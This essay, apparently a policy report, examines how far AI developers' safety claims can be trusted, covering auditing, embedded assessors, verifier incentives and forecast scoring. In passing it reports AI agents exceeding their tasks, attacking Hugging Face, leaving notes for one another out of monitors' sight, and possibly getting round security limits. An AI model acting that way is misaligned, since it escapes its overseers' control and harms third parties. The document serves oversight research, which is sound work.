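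Cruise is a clear example of selective disclosure. Its statements were largely true, but they omitted the fact that mattered most for judging whether its software was safe. The case is easier to judge than a forecast because the event had already happened and the company had video of it. The law firm's finding differed from the later admission, which shows how hard it can be to establish intent even with access to a company's staff and records.

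### Accuracy claims in hospitals

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions for medical staff. It advertised a rate of severe "hallucinations", or invented statements, of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. The company settled in 2024 without paying a fine, and agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to disclose its product's known risks. It denied wrongdoing, and the allegation remains unproven.

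To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of severe hallucinations was below one in 100,000, Pieces would have needed experts to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find none. If they had found one, the company would have needed to check even more. A buyer could have judged the figure without access to the software by asking how many summaries the company had checked.

Epic, a large supplier of hospital records systems, told hospitals that its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had accuracy scores between 0.76 and 0.83. The score is the chance that the tool gives a higher risk rating to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test covering 38,455 hospital stays and found a score of 0.63. The tool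 missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

The Epic case shows that a developer's accuracy figure may not apply in a new setting, but it is weak evidence that Epic misled anyone. Hospitals treat different patients and define sepsis differently, and Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the tool for their own hospital. Epic later redesigned the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. In a separate randomised trial at an Ohio hospital, patients received antibiotics sooner when staff could see the tool's score, so the tool could be useful despite its poor accuracy in Michigan.

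### US actions against inflated AI claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought cases against several companies over advertising claims about what their AI could do. All of these were benefit claims made to customers.

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It sold "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether its service matched a human lawyer | Paid $193,000 and had to warn past subscribers |
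| Evolv | Its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects | They missed some weapons, including a knife later used in a school stabbing, and flagged harmless items | Had to let some schools cancel their contracts |
| Workado | Its tool recognised AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy | Accuracy on general text was 53 per cent | Had to have evidence for future claims |

The companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. In each case, though, the claim could be tested soon after customers bought the product. None of these companies develops frontier models, and none of the claims concerned catastrophic risk. The cases show that AI companies sometimes exaggerate benefits, but they are little evidence of how accurate a frontier developer's safety case is likely to be.

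### Tests and warnings that held up

Developers' internal tests have also led to decisions that cost them money. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, partly because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also gone beyond their assigned tasks, so this time OpenAI found a similar fault before release and acted on it. Nobody can tell from this decision how accurate OpenAI's tests are, because nobody will observe what the model would have done in customers' hands.

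Some warnings have proved accurate. In December 2025, OpenAI said that its future models were likely to reach the "High" level of cyber risk under its own framework. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first such model, although it described this as a precaution. In August it gave a similar warning that Astra could reach the "Critical" level, and within weeks it confirmed that Astra had. OpenAI made all these judgements itself, but the events of July leave little doubt that it was right that its models' cyber abilities were increasing.

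Anthropic's warning about its own standard of rigour also proved right, since within months it found both the breaches and the long gap in its classifiers. Waymo's claim about serious crashes has held up as its cars have driven farther, though Waymo produced both the early and the later figures.

An accurate warning can later count against the company that gave it, because it shows that the company understood the danger but not that it took enough precautions. California notes in its complaint that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the argument that it should have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now calls that attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. If another attack follows, a court could use that statement in the same way.

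### How to tell bias from honest error

A set of forecasts can reveal bias that a single wrong forecast rarely would, because honest errors should fall on both sides of the actual outcome. Flyvbjerg and colleagues made this argument about transport projects. If most of a developer's errors make its models look safer or more useful than they are, bias is a more likely explanation than chance.

Suppose a developer makes ten independent forecasts of how often its model will misbehave, and all ten miss to some extent. If each error is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that nine or more are too low is:

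(10 + 1) ÷ 2^10 ≈ 1 per cent

If a developer underestimated the risk in nine of ten forecasts, that would be good evidence of bias, while five underestimates and five overestimates would suggest random error. The size of the errors also matters. A developer that slightly overestimates five minor risks and greatly underestimates five serious ones has an even split, but its reports would still be dangerously reassuring.

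The best technical forecasts do not all make the developer's models look safer than they are. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast rare failures, and only about a third of their estimates were too low. Outsiders cannot easily check broad assurances such as "we test our models securely" in this way, because these assurances include no number or date.

A developer's errors can all lean one way without being dishonest. The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed underestimated AI progress several times, and the UK AI Security Institute's trend estimates were too low for the latest models. Neither organisation earns money from selling those models. A developer could likewise have understated its agents' abilities because AI improved faster than almost everyone expected. It is more informative to compare the developer's estimates with those of disinterested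 forecasters who answered the same question with similar information. If the developer's estimates are consistently more favourable to its product, its interest in the answer becomes a likelier explanation.

Internal records can provide stronger evidence than incident counts of whether a company's forecast was honest. If a company published a forecast of one failure in 10,000 while its own researchers expected one in 100, the people who chose the published figure could not have made an honest mistake unless they had a good reason to reject the researchers' estimate. California's access to OpenAI's documents could provide this kind of evidence.

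### Why a few public cases cannot settle it

Almost all the failed claims described above favoured the company that made them, partly because of how such claims come to public attention. Regulators sue companies for hiding dangers or exaggerating benefits, not for overstating dangers, and accurate claims seldom make the news.

Journalists are more likely to learn that a developer understated a risk than that it overstated one, which can make an unbiased developer look biased. Suppose a developer makes 100 claims about risk, of which 80 are accurate, ten understate the danger and ten overstate it. Journalists learn of eight understatements, because something went wrong, and of one overstatement. If nine errors were drawn at random from an unbiased developer's claims, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that eight or more were understatements. A reader who forgot how the cases came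 to light would therefore wrongly conclude that the developer was biased.

Some failures are also missing from the public record. California's figure of more than 80 incidents suggests that outsiders had not found most of OpenAI's losses of control, and OpenAI itself may have missed others. A developer with poor monitoring could have a better public record than one that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds. For example, Anthropic would have appeared more reliable in August if it had never searched its old test records.

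Related failures should not count as separate evidence. OpenAI's agents exploited the same internal server repeatedly between May and July, so a few bad decisions about one system may have caused many of the incidents. The number of incidents also means little without the number of test runs. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 8 per cent in 1,000 runs, but 0.0008 per cent in 10 million.

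## What makes a submission more credible?

Many of the failures described above became known only through an accident, a lawsuit or a hacked company's complaint. Regulators and developers could instead have outsiders check claims routinely, and make sure a developer loses something when a claim turns out to be wrong. Early versions of some of these checks exist for AI, and others have a longer record in medicine and finance.

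### How much does an auditor need to see?

Access to internal records makes selective disclosure harder. Someone with only a system card cannot tell whether the developer ran ten tests and reported four. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor has checked for itself. AAL-1 corresponds to limited assurance and AAL-2 to moderate assurance.

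| Level | What the auditor sees | What it can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the customer interface and what the company provides | How one system behaves, if the company's information is right | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Extensive internal documents and staff interviews | How the company as a whole manages risk, relying less on its word | A near-term goal for leading developers |
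| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the company's whole account | That the company has not deceived it about anything important | Not yet |

If an AAL-1 auditor had examined OpenAI in June 2026, it could not have seen that agents were leaving notes for one another on an internal server. An AAL-2 auditor could have interviewed the team that had noticed this in May, but only if the auditor knew whom to ask. An AAL-4 auditor would not have depended on anyone's willingness to mention it. The paper also recommends that auditors see how a company allocates its computing power, which could reveal a training run that the company had left out of its account.

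OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research is evidence that access helps. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, one researcher from each of the two outside organisations had access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some of its technical staff for three weeks. They found the flaw that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring, which nobody could have found by reading a system card. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security limits and act with a user's full permissions.

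Some dangerous behaviour may be hard to find without looking inside the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests for deception and loss of control need access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers ("white-box" access).

Auditors who have access to a developer's records may still not understand them. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. As developers' own agents produce more of the records, auditors will have even more to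 read.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently rule out that a determined company has misled it. Some of the paper's 48 authors also work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies followed the paper's advice.

### What OpenAI's embedded assessors can do

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company's November agreements with four organisations provide less than that. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes most of the terms.

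| Assessor | Main question | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
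| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways that its tests missed? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning, test transcripts and safety case documents | A report covering released models only |

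**Scope.** METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining human control and that models have not tried to undermine it during internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. None of the four assessments is mainly about whether OpenAI's sandboxes are secure, so four favourable reports would not show that another escape is unlikely.

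OpenAI had described a wider role for outside assessors two months earlier. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted them to assess safety cases for training, testing, internal use and release, and to check whether its teams had followed the conditions in those cases. That last check would have addressed one of the main faults that the summer's incidents exposed, but it is not the main purpose of any of the November assessments.

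**Access to people and records.** OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. NPR reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. Employees therefore cannot use this channel to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

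Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been its technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* makes the same factual point about its own pilot, saying that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

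**Conflicts of interest.** Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each participating Transluce employee and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols on disclosing conflicts and on "cool off periods". Generally, a cooling-off period stops someone from moving straight between a developer and an organisation that audits it.

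Developers worry that an assessor will take secrets to a rival, while readers worry that it will be lenient to win more work. Approving an assessor's staff helps with the developer's worry but not with the readers'. Anything Goodfire publishes should also mention its relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

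If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal first to its contact at the company, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive Transluce's full report. This lets people other than the managers responsible for the model see the evidence, but the committee is still part of the organisation being assessed.

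**Publication.** Transluce controls the wording of its report, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse. These terms improve on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

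However, Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model deceived people, the committee would learn of it, but not the public. This is a significant omission because some of the most serious recent failures happened during testing and training, before release.

Constantin adds that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is common practice with software flaws, because attackers could exploit a flaw published before the company had fixed it. The period should have a fixed end, or a developer could delay publication by making repairs slowly. An opinion piece in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should settle disputes over redactions. The published report would still include the evaluator's conclusion and record any serious disagreement.

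Submissions would be more credible if developers did not choose the date of assessment, since they can pick a flattering moment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to this. METR asked each participating company for access to its most capable internal models and for information about how it used and monitored AI. The exercise covers companies rather than single models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of whether a release is planned. The companies still decided which private facts METR could publish.

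### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has so far relied more on outsiders reading its reports than inspecting its records. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The Trust can therefore reject a reviewer it considers too lenient, but it cannot choose a harsher one whom Anthropic has not proposed.

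METR's published reviews indicate what this kind of scrutiny can achieve. A careful reader could spot the weakness in February's staff survey from the document itself. METR's reviewers had only the August report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions about misalignment followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was accurate. No outsider could have discovered the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers by reading its reports.

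To judge a safety case properly, an outside party would need to see both the whole argument and the original records behind it. OpenAI's assessors can examine original records, but only for narrow questions. METR could read Anthropic's whole argument about misalignment, but not the underlying records.

Anthropic has also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. According to the Financial Express, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. This would be a stronger promise than OpenAI's if Anthropic kept to it when a finding was embarrassing. But Anthropic told its staff not to discuss model architectures with METR, which shows that a company can accept the principle of independent evaluation and still limit evaluators' access.

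### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor with full access may still be lenient if its income depends on the company it audits. One proposed solution is a market of licensed private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023, and Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a similar one. In the version Scholl describes, the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that volunteer for certification get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that fails to enforce the standards can lose its licence.

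Supporters of a market of private verifiers point to the shortage of technical expertise in government. A private organisation can pay higher salaries than government and change its tests faster than a legislature can change a law. Verifiers would also compete to develop better tests. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that verifiers could keep technical facts separate from political decisions about how to act on those facts.

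Scholl expects the verifiers to compete on speed and price instead, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier earns $5 million a year from each of ten developers. If it refuses to certify one of them and that developer moves to a competitor, the verifier loses $5 million. If it certifies an unsafe model and has a 1 per cent chance of losing its licence and a year's revenue of $50 million, its expected loss is $0.5 million, a tenth as much.

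In other markets, customers sometimes prevent this. People who buy a building usually want strict fire standards because they do not want their property to burn down. Scholl thinks some buyers of AI would welcome light oversight, since a verifier that demands little leaves the developer free to work on features, and many of the people a dangerous model could harm are not its customers. He also criticises Fathom's version for omitting the power to penalise developers, which Hadfield and Clark's version gives verifiers. Without that power, a verifier's only serious sanction is to refuse certification and lose the customer.

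The threat of losing a licence may also be weak. Arthur Andersen, Enron's accounting firm, lost its customers after Enron collapsed, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. Only a handful of organisations can assess frontier models in depth, so a regulator would hesitate to ban any of these assessors.

Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers better. But verifiers could compete on accuracy if a regulator rewarded it, as the Gujarat experiment did. The regulator could have a second team repeat some of each verifier's tests, and give more work to verifiers whose results the team reproduced.

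In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled payment schemes for a market in which verifiers check AI developers for unsafe behaviour. They warn against paying verifiers only when they catch it, because developers would learn how hard verifiers look and adjust, leaving verifiers little reason to improve. They recommend paying verifiers routinely and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. The recommendation comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has tried it with AI companies.

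Rechecking also works better for measurements and tests than for broad judgements about risk. An engineer can measure a factory's smoke again the next day, and a second team can repeat a test of whether a model finds security flaws. No one can recheck a judgement that the yearly risk of catastrophe is low in the same way, so a regulator could at most ask whether the verifier had followed a sound method. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors" for this purpose, modelled on the body that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. It also calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms, so that a developer cannot give the work to whichever auditor accepts the weakest terms.

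### Rewarding people who find flaws

Because of confirmation bias, a safety case needs somebody whose job is to argue against it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a colleague is already assigned to write a dissent, but research on groups suggests that assigning a dissenter only partly solves the problem. In a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than groups in which somebody had been told to play devil's advocate. A developer could therefore give the task to someone who already doubts the safety case, and let outside critics contribute too.

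A developer or regulator could also pay reviewers for each defeater that an independent judge accepts. Many software companies already run similar "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for each security flaw they report. A flat payment per defeater may encourage reviewers to submit many trivial objections, so the reward should depend on how much the defeater damages the argument. A defeater that invalidates the top claim might earn 100 times as much as one that requires a footnote.

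Using two separate teams gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Software engineers have borrowed the method from biologists who count wild animals by catching, marking and catching again. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws in a safety case and the second finds 10, of which six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws:

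estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together, the teams found 16 different flaws, which leaves about four undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both teams overlook the same kind of problem, such as poor management, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The method also ignores how serious each flaw is. Still, a safety case would be more informative if it included an estimate like this and the lists used to calculate it.

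Employees can report things that no assigned critic was allowed to see. Protection from dismissal makes reporting less risky for them, and financial rewards may also encourage it. In the study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, and 14 per cent in industries without such rewards. The health-care sample was small, and the industry differs from others in many ways, but the gap is large.

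In 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting violations and preventing retaliation, adding more reporting channels and letting employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Employees still have to trust a company channel to use it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissals show the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers for a living and is not a neutral observer. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees more reluctant to speak to outsiders.

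Whistleblowers mostly reveal what someone at the company already knows. They cannot expose a dangerous model ability that nobody tested for, and an employee who sees only part of a project may misunderstand it. A regulator needs the authority to check a report before acting on it.

### Forecasts that can be scored

Developers lose little by being overconfident if nobody goes back to check. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score forecasts. The forecaster gives an event a probability, p, and the outcome, o, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

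Brier score = (p − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose two developers each claim that their safeguards will withstand three months of attacks by an outside team, one with 95 per cent confidence and the other with 60 per cent.

| Stated probability | Score if the safeguards hold | Score if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If the safeguards fail, the confident developer's score is two and a half times as bad as the cautious one's, but if they hold, it is better. The score rewards honesty, not simply caution. Suppose the true chance that the safeguards hold is 70 per cent. A developer that says 95 per cent can expect an average score of about 0.27, and one that says 60 per cent can expect 0.22. The best possible average, 0.21, comes from saying exactly 70 per cent.

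One result proves little, so the developer needs to make many forecasts. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in 1977 that American weather forecasters, who learn within a day whether they were right, were well calibrated. AI developers could get similarly quick feedback by forecasting how many jailbreaks outsiders will find, how often agents will exceed their permissions, or what score a second team will get when it repeats a capability test.

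Catastrophes are too rare for a developer's forecasts of them to be scored usefully. If one developer puts the yearly chance of disaster at one in 10,000 and another puts it at one in 100, their scores after a year without a disaster are almost identical. Developers therefore have to forecast the smaller failures that would probably come first. A good record on those makes a developer's judgement of larger risks more believable, though judging larger risks may require different knowledge.

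A developer could also improve its score by choosing easy questions, so the regulator or auditor should choose most of them and compare the developer's answers with a simple forecast, such as that nothing will change. If the simple forecast has an average error of 0.12 and the developer's is 0.10, the developer has reduced the error by only about 17 per cent. Someone other than the developer should record the outcomes, because a developer that forecast few incidents would look better if it failed to report some.

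Developers should register benefit claims in the same way before they have the results. Otherwise a company can measure ten kinds of benefit and announce only the largest. Medicine offers some evidence that registration helps. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57 per cent) found a significant benefit in their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, two of 25 (8 per cent) did. Standard care also improved over time, which may have made new treatments look less useful, but the size of the fall suggests that some of the earlier successes depended on choosing the outcome late.

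Most benefit claims about frontier AI are too vague to register as predictions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that AI is already accelerating scientific discovery and helping people find treatments for diseases, but gives no figure or date. A claim that a model will cut the time hospital doctors spend on notes by 20 per cent within six months would be more useful because it could be proved wrong. The developer should name the hospitals and the comparison group in advance, and say how confident it is. Readers could then compare the developer's record on benefits with its record on risks. The comparison could reveal a bias that no single document would show, such as consistently overestimating benefits and underestimating risks.

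### Approval in stages, with an expiry date

A developer that releases a model in stages can decide for itself when to begin the next stage. Under staged approval, a regulator or an independent board would make that decision, using reports on the release so far. A safety case for the first stage would also state what evidence would justify the second, so that the developer could not lower the standard after seeing the results.

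If approval expires after six months, the developer must produce enough evidence to keep the model available, whereas a permanently approved model stays available unless the regulator gathers enough evidence to withdraw it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true, even if this happens within days. It proposes combining occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or serious incident and automated monitoring of how the model behaves from day to day.

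The FDA's accelerated approval of drugs shows both the appeal and the weakness of approval in stages. A company can sell a drug because of an early sign of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, if it promises to run another trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. In 2024, Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received this approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 43 per cent of them, yet the FDA had converted 63 per cent to full approval. Another 15 per cent were still waiting for a decision.

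Patients got some useful drugs years earlier, but the second decision was less strict than the plan suggested. A drug is hard to withdraw once doctors and patients rely on it, and a frontier model that thousands of businesses have built into their products would be hard to withdraw for the same reason. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. An AI regulator could likewise require working monitoring and incident reporting before the first stage begins.

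Staged approval cannot help much once a model's weights are public, or if the first stage causes a disaster. When the harms could be that severe, the first approval decision has to be strict.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

Competition weakens all these remedies, since a developer that waits for an auditor may fall behind one that does not. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds, which would reduce this problem if every frontier developer had to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, along with other tests.

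OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the company measures this on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent and the later model about 47 per cent.

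Developers could check a threshold based on perplexity early, before they train a model to follow instructions or use tools, and the model would have less opportunity to behave differently because it recognises a test. But outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures without the code sample, and if OpenAI published the sample, later models might learn it during training and get misleadingly good scores.

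Comparing companies is difficult partly because each developer divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total log loss of 800. If the first divides the file into 1,000 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.80. If the second divides it into 1,150, its average is about 0.70. A rule that stops companies whose models average below 0.75 would stop only the second. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem, but a company that trains mostly on code would still do better on a sample of code than on other text.

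An auditor could make the measure more trustworthy by keeping its own secret sample of varied texts and running every company's models on it. The auditor would still have to confirm that a company had handed over its most capable model, which again requires access to internal records.

Even a perfectly measured threshold would not show what a model can do once it reaches that threshold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7. He says the company does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A developer could use the threshold to decide when to stop and investigate, but would need other evidence to decide to continue.

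For the first threshold, OpenAI wants that evidence to focus on whether people can monitor the model. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that his proposal does not define the milestone or specify how to measure it or who would verify it. Infocom adds that OpenAI has not specified how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play. If each developer decided for itself whether its monitoring had reached the milestone, a shared limit would have the same weakness as the companies' current safety frameworks.
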